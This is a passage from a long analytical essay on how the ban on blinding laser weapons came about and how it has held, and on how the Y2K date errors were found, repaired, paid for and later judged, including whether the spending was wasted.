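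Armies do openly use dazzlers, which are meant to blind people only for a moment. American soldiers in Iraq pointed green ones at drivers who approached checkpoints too fast. Article 1 of the protocol does not cover dazzlers because they are not designed to cause permanent blindness, although Article 2 still requires precautions. Doswald-Beck warns that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. At 50 metres, the beam covers about a hundredth of the area it covers at 500 metres, so the light is about a hundred times as intense. A dazzler can be a humane alternative to a bullet, but whether it blinds someone permanently depends partly on how far away they are and whether the soldier has judged that distance correctly.

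High-energy lasers, which burn through equipment, are also spreading. In August 2026 the US military used one in southern Texas to bring down three drones belonging to a Mexican drug cartel, as Stone (2026) reported in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*. Days later the Navy's top officer ordered that sailors get such lasers as soon as possible, according to Ceder's *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (2026). The protocol permits both. A high-energy laser can blind a bystander, but Article 3 exempts blinding that is incidental to a legitimate use.

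Thirty years after the ban, there seems to be no well-documented case of an army using a laser built to blind people permanently. Without inspections, countries could stockpile these lasers secretly, but mass blinding in a war would be very hard to hide.

### Why armies have gone without them

One explanation is that the protocol banned so little. Armies kept their rangefinders, target designators, dazzlers and anti-drone lasers, and Watts thinks the wording that protected such uses helped get the protocol adopted. But this doesn't fully explain why armies do not appear to have rushed to build lasers that blind people looking through binoculars or gunsights, which are the most obvious gap in the ban and arguably remain legal. Doswald-Beck noticed in 1996 that governments were following the protocol's general purpose rather than its exact wording.

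Another explanation is that the weapon was not much use, so giving it up was easy. This is where Watts's comparison with other weapons helps. He looks for traits that make governments willing to accept limits on a weapon ("regulation-tolerant") or unwilling ("regulation-resistant"), and settles on six:

- effectiveness, especially whether the weapon reaches enemies that others cannot, or wins wars;
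- novelty, where the record is mixed;
- deployment, since armies seldom surrender what they have already bought and trained with;
- medical compatibility, meaning whether field hospitals can treat the wounds;
- disruptiveness, or the power to overturn the existing military order;
- notoriety among the public.

Blinding lasers look easy to regulate in nearly every respect that Watts considers. They were barely deployed, the wounds were untreatable, and campaigners had made them notorious. Wind and gravity don't deflect a laser beam, but it needs a clear line of sight, and Watts doubts that it could reach anyone a rifle could not. The exception is novelty, because he counts lasers among the new weapons that took long and sustained effort to regulate.

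Almost every trait of blinding lasers points the same way, so this case alone cannot show which one mattered. Comparing other weapons helps. Napalm and other incendiary weapons cause horrific burns and drew intense campaigns to outlaw them, but they can also reach soldiers deep inside bunkers. Governments restricted their use near civilians and left them lawful against troops. Nuclear weapons are even more horrifying, and the countries that have them have refused any specific limit on them under the laws of war. Governments had little trouble banning plastic fragments that X-rays cannot detect, which were of little military use. This evidence suggests that horror is rarely enough to get a weapon banned when it works well. Landmines are the main exception. They were useful and widely deployed, yet most countries gave them up, though the United States, Russia and China resisted.

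The claim that armies abandon weapons because they are ineffective is somewhat circular, since people tend to decide that a weapon was ineffective after armies have abandoned it. The Pentagon's 1995 remark that it could find no military requirement for blinding lasers has the same weakness. The official who made it was defending a decision to give them up, and the Army signed a contract to buy one in the same season. Watts also concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon itself.

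The third explanation is that deliberate blinding became stigmatised, and governments came to see it as something a respectable army does not do. In May 1995 the ICRC declared that blinding as a method of warfare was already illegal. Carnahan, in *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, calls this a striking departure, because the organisation had never before publicly condemned a specific method of warfare in that way.

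One incident suggests that the stigma against blinding lasers extends further than the law. When the US Navy prepared to send a $40 million laser to the Persian Gulf in late 2014, its chief of research, Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, said the military would respect the Geneva Convention, "which prohibits weapons that blind", and would not aim the laser directly at people to kill them. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, corrected him in *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* (Just Security, 2015), explaining that the ban is in a different treaty, that it covers only lasers designed to blind, and that no rule forbids killing enemy sailors with a laser. An officer who makes Klunder's mistake is likely to be more careful with lasers than the law requires.

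Better evidence could separate these explanations. The most useful would be internal records in which a commander asked for a blinding laser and a lawyer or minister refused, since that would show that the ban stopped something an army wanted. Evidence from countries outside the treaty would also help. Iran and North Korea are free to build blinding lasers, and the technology is decades old. If they had tried them and lost interest, low military value would look like the main reason for restraint. If they had built thousands, the restraint of other countries would look more like an effect of the ban. Outsiders know too little about either arsenal to tell. A third test would be whether the parties still refused to buy the weapon after someone made it much more useful, for instance by automating the search for eyes across a battlefield.

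The closest thing to such a test so far is the American rifle laser. The ban's wording arguably allowed it, and the Army valued it enough to order it, but the Pentagon still cancelled it. The laser's low value probably made that decision easy, but without the campaign and the negotiations in Vienna it would most likely have entered service, and other armies would have had a reason to copy it. The ban therefore seems to have mattered, mainly by stopping a mediocre weapon before anyone had time to improve it or get used to it.

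### Killing instead of blinding

Dunlap's main complaint is that the law treats blinding as worse than killing. A warship may burn an enemy sailor to death with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him. In Just Security, he asks whether this obliges armies to kill people when a less deadly weapon would have been enough.

Before the ban, the ICRC argued in part, as Dunlap quotes, that sight provides 80 to 90 percent of our sensory stimulation, so a blinded person is "virtually unable to work or to function independently". It added that nobody would recover from a blinding laser. Dunlap finds this insulting to blind people, many of whom work and live happily, and medically out of date. Stanford Law School's *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons* (2016) supports his view with psychological research in which people's reported well-being soon returned to its earlier level after injuries as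 serious as blindness.

He is right that the ICRC exaggerated how helpless blind people are. The exaggeration was unnecessary, since an injury can be terrible without making life not worth living. He was too optimistic about medicine, because treatments for a badly damaged retina still restore only part of a person's sight.

But Dunlap does not address the ICRC's better argument, that armies would use lasers alongside guns. Soldiers would be most likely to use a laser instead of a gun at checkpoints and in hostage rescues, where the protocol already allows them to use dazzlers. So the law rarely forces anyone to choose between killing a person and permanently blinding them.

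In a second post, Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, Dunlap argues more broadly that a ban on a particular technology locks in a "snapshot in time" of the science. One of his examples is from 1991, when American tanks fitted with ploughs buried Iraqi soldiers alive in their trenches. The law allowed this but forbade using tear gas to drive the soldiers out. He would rather judge each use of a weapon by its effects, under general principles such as avoiding unnecessary suffering.

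The US Army's lawyers and the ICRC had applied the same general rule against unnecessary suffering to blinding lasers and reached opposite conclusions, so governments needed a more specific rule. Dunlap's worry about outdated science is still a good reason to review such a rule from time to time, and the Vienna conference left the definition of blindness open to revision.

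## Y2K to 31 December 1999: how the date errors were repaired

Y2K consisted of small mistakes in millions of separate programs and chips, and each owner had to find and correct their own. Nobody could settle much of it in a few days at a conference, the way the biologists did at Asilomar and the diplomats did in Vienna. In other ways the problem was unusually easy. Programmers knew what the fault was, everyone knew the date on which it would do most damage, and a company that ignored it would bear much of the loss itself.

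### What two digits did to a date

A program that stores years as two digits works out someone's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1965, it correctly gets 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but in 2000 it gets 00 − 65 = −65. Depending on its code, the program may then stop, print the negative age, or drop the minus sign, treat the 35-year-old as 65 and start paying them a pension. The same fault puts records in the wrong order, because 00 comes before 99, and makes a bank card that expires in 00 look almost a century out of date.

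A crash was often better than a hidden error, because people noticed it. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that a program might produce false data that nobody detected until much later. Its users would then have to correct all the accumulated errors while still looking for the cause.

Two-digit years made sense at first because they saved space. Early computer records copied the layout of punched cards, which had 80 columns and held about one character in each. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who reportedly told Congress that he had written such programs himself, was proud of the space he saved, and never thought they would last more than a few years. Memory later became cheap, but new programs had to exchange data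 with old ones, so the two-digit format survived.

Martyn Thomas led the international Y2K business of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche for several years, so he had a professional stake in the problem, but he also saw a lot of it at first hand. He lists several other kinds of fault:

- Many personal computers had a clock chip that counted only the last two digits and kept the century separately, usually at 19. When 99 became 00, some of these machines jumped back to 1980. One make of start-up software from 1994 and 1995 sent the clock back to 1994, and no other program could correct it.
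- Programmable controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, traffic lights and safety shutdowns, mostly used two-digit years too. Often nobody had written down how their programs worked.
- Some programs got the leap year wrong. A year divisible by 100 is not normally a leap year, but one divisible by 400 is, so 2000 had a 29 February. Programmers who thought every fourth year was a leap year got this right by luck. Those who knew the rule about 100 but not the one about 400 got it wrong.
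- Programmers had used 99 as a code for "last record in the file", and 00 for records to ignore. Those codes were now about to turn up as real years.

### Ways of repairing a date

Repairing the date errors, usually called remediation, meant finding and correcting them, then testing the corrections. Changing one date was easy. Nunno (1999), in *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a briefing for Congress, explains that the difficulty was managing the work across all the systems that had to operate together. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, says in a Columbia Engineering oral history that a bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs. Giving one program four-digit years meant also changing the program that supplied its data, then the program that supplied that one, and so on back to outside companies.

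Organisations also had to find out what hardware and software they had. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas once spoke to 60 IT directors from a large British group and found that none was confident that they could rebuild the company's key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had made undocumented improvements in their private copies of the programs and then left. Sometimes the source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit, no longer existed.

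The main repairs work differently for the person born in 1965:

| Repair | Age calculated in 2000 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Store four-digit years | 2000 − 1965 = 35 | Slow and expensive, because all the stored data and every connected program must change too |
| Windowing: read 00–49 as 2000–2049 and 50–99 as 1950–1999 | 2000 − 1965 = 35 | It fails when dates fall outside the window, and connected systems need the same window |
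| Subtract 28 from every year | 72 − 37 = 35 | Every date needs converting on its way in and out, and the two digits still run out in the end |
| Turn only the computer's clock back, here to 1972 | 72 − 65 = 7 | Anything that depends on the real date is wrong |
| Replace the whole system | 35, if the new one works | Big computer projects tend to run late |

Windowing was cheaper than storing four digits because the old data could stay as it was. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) reports that people had at first considered four-digit years far superior, but time was running out. With the window in the table, a person born in 1940 appears to have been born in 2040, so a pension office would need an earlier cut-off. If the pension office chose 20 and a bank chose 50, a year stored as 35 would mean 1935 at the pension office and 2035 at the bank.

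Windowing also only postponed the problem. Some officials expected to replace their systems before the windows ran out. A sceptic in Route Fifty's *Windowing could make Y2K linger* (1999) compared this to how people had once discounted the year 2000, which seems fair. One of the windows Thomas describes ended in 2019, and he says no one knows how many systems will fail when their windows end.

The third repair used 28 years because the pattern of weekdays and leap years repeats at that interval. For example, 1 January fell on a Saturday in both 1972 and 2000. A program that calculated weekly wages or weekend interest could therefore run as if 2000 were 1972, as long as the dates people saw were converted.

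The crudest method was to turn back the clock and change nothing else. This could work for a heating controller that only needed the day of the week, but not for a system that calculated ages or debts. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), claims that most repairs outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks. That proportion is doubtful, because the same report says little was known about other countries' systems, but the method was evidently common.

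Replacement removed the old code, and suppliers liked to recommend it because it earned them more. According to Thomas, most companies then could not resist adding new features, so the projects grew, ran close to the deadline and got too little testing. One witness told Congress that about 80 percent of computer projects costing more than $5 million fail. Even if that figure is too high, replacement was risky for anyone who started late.

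All of these repairs needed testing, usually by setting the clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999. When engineers did this at the Millennium Dome, the exhibition hall in London, the error messages scrolled off the screen too fast to read. Corrections often introduce new mistakes elsewhere in a program, and a system that works alone may still fail when it exchanges dates with another. *The Year 2000 Problem* (House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, 1998) therefore allowed at least nine months for testing and independent checks, more time than an organisation had left if it finished its repairs in the autumn of 1999.

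### Warnings and early failures

Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, was warning about two-digit years by 1970. He wanted the US government to declare a national year of the computer and use it to promote four-digit years. He told The Irish Times (*The return of a living legend*) that 86 organisations supported him but President Nixon refused to sign because he distrusted computers. Bemer's published warnings, which the Computer History Museum dates to 1971 and 1979, had little effect, though the second appeared in a widely read magazine.

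De Jager noticed the problem in 1978, when he was a computer operator at IBM working on a system for bank tellers. His boss pointed out that 2000 was 22 years away and told him, "Relax, somebody will fix it by then." Companies expected to replace their programs long before 2000, so a manager in 1978 could reasonably think the chance of loss was close to zero. The mistake was to keep giving the same answer for another fifteen years while the old programs stayed in use.

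People changed their minds mostly because computers began to fail. Programs had to handle the year 2000 at different times, depending on how far ahead they calculated dates. A lender writing 30-year mortgages would have run into the problem in 1970, and a company with five-year contracts in 1995. The damage therefore began small and early, which gave owners feedback that the scientists at Asilomar never had.

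Not all the well-known stories about early failures are well supported. Thomas says that in the late 1980s the British retailer Marks & Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. But in his lecture he introduces the story with "it was said", and in the oral history he isn't certain that the retailer was Marks & Spencer. In 1992 an infant class in Winona, Minnesota, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join because a computer had stored her year of birth as 88.

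Better-documented failures affected ordinary business records. In 1995 computers at the Unum Life Insurance Company deleted 700 records of brokers' licences because a program read expiry dates of 00 as 1900. The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug* reports that when the manufacturer Corning began entering contracts that ended in 2000, its system crashed and took several weeks to fix.

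An aluminium plant had a worse accident on 31 December 1996. Its controllers worked out the date by subtracting the number of days so far from 366. Because 1996 was a leap year, that day was number 366 and the result was zero. The program accepted only positive numbers, so it shut the plant down and damaged equipment. Engineers at a sister plant in Tasmania with the same software heard in time to switch to manual control, which saved millions of dollars. This was a leap-year error rather than the two-digit fault, but it showed that a trivial date error could stop heavy machinery.

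De Jager published the article "Doomsday 2000" in the magazine *Computerworld* in 1993 and spent the rest of the decade campaigning. He did not correct any code himself. He asked people to test their own systems and to say so publicly if they found he was wrong.

Tests like these often produced alarming results. In 1997 Chrysler closed its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked, and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks also failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. A test on a North Sea oil rig disabled the system that detects hydrogen sulphide, a deadly gas. In 1998 a Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing unusual. The computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

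Tests with dramatic results got more attention than those with dull ones, so they are a poor guide to how common the fault was. Tests by the food company Kraft are more useful. Kraft tested 832 programmable controllers in its factories and found that about 83 used dates and that about 4 percent of those, or roughly three, had faults. But it could not have known which three without testing, and it regarded all of them as critical because a faulty one might leave food undercooked.

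Estimates of how many embedded chips (those built into equipment) had date problems fell sharply as this kind of evidence accumulated. In 1998 the House committee reported that 2 to 5 percent of perhaps 25 billion chips had the problem, or at least 500 million. By the last quarter of 1999, the failure rate predicted from test results was 0.001 percent, or about 250,000 chips. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since a chip can have a date fault without failing, but the worst fears about chips were clearly greatly exaggerated.

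### Why managers started paying

In many organisations, an expert knew about Y2K years before the people who controlled the budget did. In a British survey of May 1995, 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15 percent of senior managers were, and 8 percent of organisations had carried out a full audit. At the US Department of Transportation, the highways agency learned of the fault in the late 1980s, but the official who became the department's acting chief information officer in August 1996 said he had not heard of it until then.

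Managers also had a reason to delay. The House committee noted that repairs brought an organisation no new benefit and took money from projects that did. Many managers hoped that someone would invent an automatic fix. They would probably have acted eventually, since they would lose money if their own computers failed, but a few outside pressures made them act sooner.

Auditors were among the most effective at getting companies to act. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they would need assurance that critical systems would keep working in 2000. Without it, they might be unable to approve the accounts on the assumption that the business would continue. This made a technical question a matter for the board of directors. Companies then demanded certificates from their suppliers. Thomas says that some suppliers forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment that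 they knew had never contained a clock.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, wanted investors to have the information as well. Its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) told companies to describe their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. A company had to ignore its own repairs when deciding whether the problem was serious enough to report, so it could not stay silent on the grounds that it had the repairs under control. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, wrote to executives of more than 9,000 companies that week, as the agency announced in *Chairman Levitt Sends Letter to Public Companies re Year 2000 Disclosure* (1998).

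Only 10 percent of the annual reports companies filed in early 1997 contained the words "Year 2000". After the SEC's staff issued more detailed instructions in January 1998, 70 percent did. Many of the statements were vague, and mentioning the problem didn't mean a company had fixed it. The Senate Special Committee compared companies' self-reporting to students grading their own tests. Still, an executive who had to sign such a statement would at least have asked someone whether it was true.

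Large companies also pressed their business partners to fix date errors. In October 1997 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors sent questionnaires to 50,000 supplier sites, according to The Auto Channel's *AIAG Year 2000 Task Force Implements Common Assessment Program For Automotive Suppliers* (1997). A car plant has to stop if it runs out of one part, so the carmakers' own repairs would not have kept production going if a supplier failed. Visa, the credit card network, found that a tenth of shop terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999. It asked banks to stop issuing such cards for a while, then threatened to fine banks every month if they left the problem uncorrected.

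These pressures were weaker for small organisations. In early 1999 the Senate committee reported that more than 90 percent of doctors' offices had not yet addressed the problem, and that in one survey over 40 percent of small businesses planned to do nothing. Waiting to repair whatever broke became known as "fix on failure". This was a sensible enough plan for a shop that could write receipts by hand for a week, but if a doctor's office or a small electricity company did the same, other people would bear part of the loss.

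### Lawsuits and shared information

Fear of being sued gave companies a reason to fix their systems but also discouraged them from sharing what they learned. Some speculative forecasts put the cost of Y2K litigation as high as $1 trillion, more than any of the usual estimates for the repairs. A company that told others its product was safe might have to defend that statement in court, so engineers who had tested a machine hesitated to share the result with others who owned the same machine.

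Congress tried to solve this with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). According to FindLaw's summary, courts generally could not accept a company's readiness disclosures as proof against it unless it had acted in bad faith or committed fraud. The Act also gave competitors a very narrow exemption from antitrust law. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous suits and encouraged companies to settle Y2K disputes out of court. The 1998 Act seems well designed because it protected honest statements without excusing companies whose products failed. Some lawyers thought disclosure had never increased anyone's liability, but companies that believed it did would still have kept quiet.

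The Act's effect is hard to measure. Four months later the Senate committee was still complaining that fear of lawsuits kept disclosures to a bare minimum. The committee was much more positive in its final report, which described test results spreading widely through trade associations and company websites. By then the deadline was also much closer, so the Act cannot explain all of the improvement.

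### Governments as coordinators

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. He chose John Koskinen, a retired White House budget official, to lead it. The Council set up more than 20 working groups for sectors such as energy, telecommunications and banking, in which federal agencies worked with trade associations. The Council mostly shared information instead of issuing orders. The Senate committee thought there was no time to write new regulations, except in industries such as finance that were already closely regulated.

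The government also had its own computers to fix. In August 1998 only half of about 7,300 critical federal systems were ready. The House committee, which was giving the administration grades of F and D, projected that 66 percent would be ready by March 1999, the President's deadline for repairs. The figure reached 79 percent that March and 99 percent by November (Dorobek, 1999, *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*). The projection had assumed that agencies would keep working at the same speed, but Congress had since approved $3.35 billion in emergency money, and the deadline was getting closer. These figures covered only the systems that agencies had classed as critical.

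Britain set up Taskforce 2000, a joint public and private body, in 1996 to warn businesses about the date errors. The Labour government elected in 1997 wanted a better-funded body, so it set up Action 2000 to run alongside the taskforce. Action 2000's budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. In its 1998 budget, the government also set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized firms learn to find and fix their own faults.

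International coordination started very late. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998, and Koskinen later said that probably half of the delegates "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, in June 1999, and nearly all of those countries had begun serious work by then. Between the two meetings, the United Nations and the World Bank helped create the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a small office in Washington. It had no power over governments, but it sent bulletins to some 400 officials about every ten days and helped organise 45 regional conferences, so that countries starting late could learn from the others.

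Starting late was less of a handicap than people feared. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's final report (2000), repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996. Experts expected the price to rise above $4 as programmers became scarce, but it fell to a few cents because automated tools became good at finding and correcting dates. A program of 300,000 lines would have cost $300,000 to $600,000 to repair in 1996, but only about $9,000 at three cents a line. Latecomers could do this only because others had started early and paid for the tools, which might not have existed if everyone had waited until 1999.

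### What the repairs cost

The best-known estimate of what the United States spent on Y2K is the Commerce Department's $100 billion, which covers government and business. The Senate committee put the federal share at $8.5 billion, and the White House budget office at $8.34 billion. These federal figures are fairly firm because agencies had to report their spending. The national total is much less certain. The research firm IDC estimated it at $134 billion, and Gartner, another research firm, at $150 billion to $225 billion.

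Estimates of the worldwide cost run from about $200 billion to $600 billion, but they do not all measure the same thing. The Cooperation Center's $200 billion covers only private organisations. IDC estimated $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion. Gartner forecast the $600 billion in 1996, before most of the work had begun. Thomas prefers $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that this is "not well evidenced".

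The cost of Y2K repairs is hard to estimate, partly because nobody agreed on what to count. A company that replaced an old computer in 1998 might have replaced it in 2001 anyway, so only part of the price was a cost of Y2K. Many organisations estimated their costs at a dollar per line of code, a figure that would have become far too high as the price of repairs fell. Forecasts of the federal government's spending were both too high and too low. Gartner predicted $30 billion, more than three times what the government spent, while the budget office's first estimate was $2.3 billion.

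Companies paid for most of the American repairs themselves. General Motors expected to spend $565 million and Citicorp $600 million. Companies are more willing to pay to prevent a disaster that would happen to them. Almost as soon as the date had passed, people began arguing about whether all this money had been well spent.

By the autumn of 1999 most of the experts were fairly calm. In November Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns". In the last days of December, card machines in British shops began rejecting valid cards because they checked four working days ahead and could not handle the year 2000. This was a nuisance for thousands of shops, but the widespread failures of this kind that some people had predicted did not happen, which Thomas took as a good sign. He still stored dried food and filled his baths with water. De Jager was tired of reporters asking whether he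 would dare to fly on New Year's Eve, so he flew from Chicago to London that night.

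## Y2K after midnight: was the money wasted?

The year 2000 reached New Zealand and Australia first. An hour later, the worst computer failure reported from either country was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date (Quiggin, 2004, *The Y2K scare*). As midnight moved west, power and phones kept working nearly everywhere. People soon began asking what the money had been for. In a survey that year of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

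### What went wrong

Computers did fail, but staff could usually fix the problems within hours or days. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected examples for its final report in February 2000. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers failed, and staff did the job by hand until 19 January. Thomas adds that a New York State video shop billed a customer $91,250, the cost of renting *The General's Daughter* for 100 years.

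A few failures were more serious. At midnight Greenwich time, a faulty Y2K repair stopped the Pentagon from processing data from its intelligence satellites. The outage lasted two and a half hours according to Thomas, and almost three according to Communications of the ACM. For several days afterwards, the Pentagon got only a trickle of data from five satellites.

In Britain, nine hospitals used a laboratory system that had worked perfectly for ten years. In January 2000 it began to get pregnant women's dates of birth wrong, which distorted their estimated risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody realized until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition. This was the kind of hidden error the Senate committee had warned about a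 year earlier. It is also the best argument against fix on failure, because that approach only works if somebody notices the failure.

The full number of failures will probably remain unknown, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize their mistakes. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany, reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had found incidents in many of them. In Britain, for example, some newborns received birth certificates dated 1900.

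The lists of failures also include some that should not be counted. The committee could not verify every case or show that a date fault had caused it, and it included an emergency-line failure in Minneapolis that it blamed on a system upgrade. Accounts of nuclear power differ widely. The committee listed minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants, Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, and *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) reports that safety systems failed at ten power stations around the world. Any total is therefore unreliable, but nobody could have hidden a week-long blackout or the collapse of a large bank, so it is safe to say that nothing on that scale happened.

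### The case that most of it was waste

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, was one of the few newspaper commentators to doubt the danger before 2000. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He also thinks people could have known this in 1999, when they still had time to change course.

His argument starts with ordinary software faults, which happen all the time and which organisations work around. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers add independent backups or make the machine fail safely, like level-crossing gates that drop when the power goes out. He thought embedded chips were especially unlikely to need the right date, since changing a battery would reset the clock and stop any machine that relied on it.

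Quiggin then turns to Gartner's estimate that 35 percent of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent later that year. That implies nearly two failures from New Year onwards for each one in 1999. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had already begun their 2000 financial year, and nobody had reported the failure of a critical system. He concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was therefore zero, even if nobody did any more repairs.

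This is good evidence against a catastrophe, but it doesn't completely rule out the risk. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was one, there was still about a 37 percent chance of seeing none, and nearly two more would have been expected afterwards. The quiet was also partly due to repairs that companies had already made. Companies also hid many glitches. In surveys before New Year, more than 70 percent said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard of almost none of them.

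That last figure also supports Quiggin's argument. If most companies had encountered the fault and repaired it without their customers noticing, fix on failure was already working for them.

The main evidence in his argument is that places that had done little to prepare had no disaster. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group warned travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Countries in Eastern Europe had more pressing problems and almost entirely ignored Y2K. Western governments planned to evacuate embassy staff from some of them, then quietly dropped some of those plans, although the host countries had done little or nothing more to prepare. In the United States, officials had worried about 23 million small businesses, many of them unprepared.

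Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get a little credit for saving money if all went well and a lot of blame if a system failed, while one who repaired everything risked almost nothing, because a quiet January would look like success (here the preparedness paradox favoured the spender). Lawsuits made the imbalance worse, because American juries had little sympathy for companies that knowingly ignored a risk, however small. Quiggin thinks this partly explains why English-speaking countries, which rely more on such lawsuits, reacted most strongly.

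This explains how people could have overspent, but it doesn't show that they did. It also applies only to the last few years before 2000. In the early 1990s, a manager who put off repairs looked thrifty, and experts who wanted to start early could not get funding. The incentives seem to have reversed around 1997, when auditors and regulators began asking questions. The same institutions may have acted too late and then spent too much.

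### A survey from before the date

Quiggin wrote his paper in 2004, when the outcome was known, but Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, reached a similar view of small organisations three weeks before the year 2000 began. Anderson had been worried at first, and in 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly in case there was chaos. In July 1998 he told his university there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption and a 15 percent chance of something smaller but still significant. He gave 60 percent to indirect damage from business failures abroad and 20 percent to no measurable economic damage.

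Cambridge then collected evidence. Departments and colleges listed their systems, picked out the critical ones, and tested them or asked the suppliers about them. The university has more than 150 such units, which include laboratories, clinics, offices and colleges that work much like hotels, so Anderson thought they made a useful sample of small and medium-sized businesses. As Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, reported, most systems were fine. The rest fell into five groups:

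- systems, mostly personal computers, that someone could put right by resetting the date after New Year;
- systems whose failure did not matter to their users, such as a heart monitor that would put the wrong date on a tape that doctors read straight away;
- instruments that researchers had built themselves, where a late repair would inconvenience only the builders;
- systems for which the supplier had delivered a software patch in time, including all the major equipment affected;
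- systems that would fail and had no patch, so the university replaced them.

The last group included some radiation counters, two systems for controlling entry to buildings and three burglar alarms. Anderson found that each of these failures had a workaround. If an electronic door failed, for instance, somebody could fit a metal lock in half an hour. He concluded that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university even if it had ignored them until January. He also concluded that the small business owner who was doing nothing was probably acting rationally. The survey probably overstated the problem, too, because some departments saw a chance to get new equipment, including one that asked for a microwave oven for its staff room.

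The survey's weak point is the group with patches. Suppliers wrote those patches because many customers demanded them, and Anderson thought the suppliers would have been sued otherwise. So the survey shows how little Cambridge gained from its own efforts while everyone else was making theirs, but not what would have happened if nobody had acted. A university can also send its students home and move a term, as Cambridge did several times during the plague, but a bank cannot stop making payments for two months. Anderson still thought that a large company might collapse, because he had worked with banks and stock markets and knew of systems they could not trade without.

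### Why the unprepared got off lightly

Anderson had also been puzzled that big British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending more than £100 million each, while similar companies in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. He wrote that they "could not both be right", and in January 2000 it seemed that the Korean and Czech companies had been right.

The Senate committee admitted that it was somewhat surprised by how well other countries had done, and gave several reasons. Nobody had known much about how far other countries depended on computers, and most had fewer computers, with fewer connections between them. Countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised. Multinational companies had fixed their foreign branches and pushed host countries to prepare. Some places had turned their clocks back, and others had switched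 to manual working or kept extra staff on duty to deal with faults.

These are plausible reasons, but some of them support Quiggin. Keeping staff on standby to deal with faults is a sensible form of fix on failure. And if turning back a clock got a power company through January, a full repair was not urgent.

The better reply is that the "unprepared" countries had done a good deal. Commentators claimed that Italy had spent only £1.6 million, but Goodwin reports that this was just the running cost of its coordination office and left out billions spent by Italian businesses and government departments. Thomas quotes estimates from the International Y2K Cooperation Center of spending in 1999 per telephone line, with the number of lines serving as a rough measure of how much technology a country had. The United States spent about $195 a line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Repairs had become far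 cheaper by then, so late starters got more for each dollar. Italy probably did at least half as much repair work per line that year as the United States.

Quiggin answers some of these points. He thinks it absurd to call Italy too backward to suffer from a computer fault, and points out that countries running older machines should have had more two-digit dates. He also asks why, if latecomers could borrow American tools and experience, Australia did not wait and do the same. That is a fair question for Australia, which had a small share of the world's computers, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools.

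The strongest evidence that the repairs mattered is the faults engineers found beforehand. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering. A manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin that without repairs its tills and parts of its supply chain "would have stopped dead". BP Exploration told Thomas's consultants that a single error they had found on its oil platforms justified the whole programme.

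People who worked on the repairs had an obvious interest in telling these stories, and it's hard to know how long each failure would have lasted. A till that stopped at nine might have been working again by noon. But it would be odd if all the stories were wrong, and the commercial ones are consistent with what happened at companies whose systems had to handle dates in 2000 before the year began. At Corning, for example, the contract system took weeks to fix.

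### The fear about chips

The sceptics were most clearly right about embedded chips. In early 1999 experts still expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. The final estimate was 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. An oil company with 40,000 microprocessors on its platforms would have had roughly 1,000 failures at the earlier rate and probably none at the final one.

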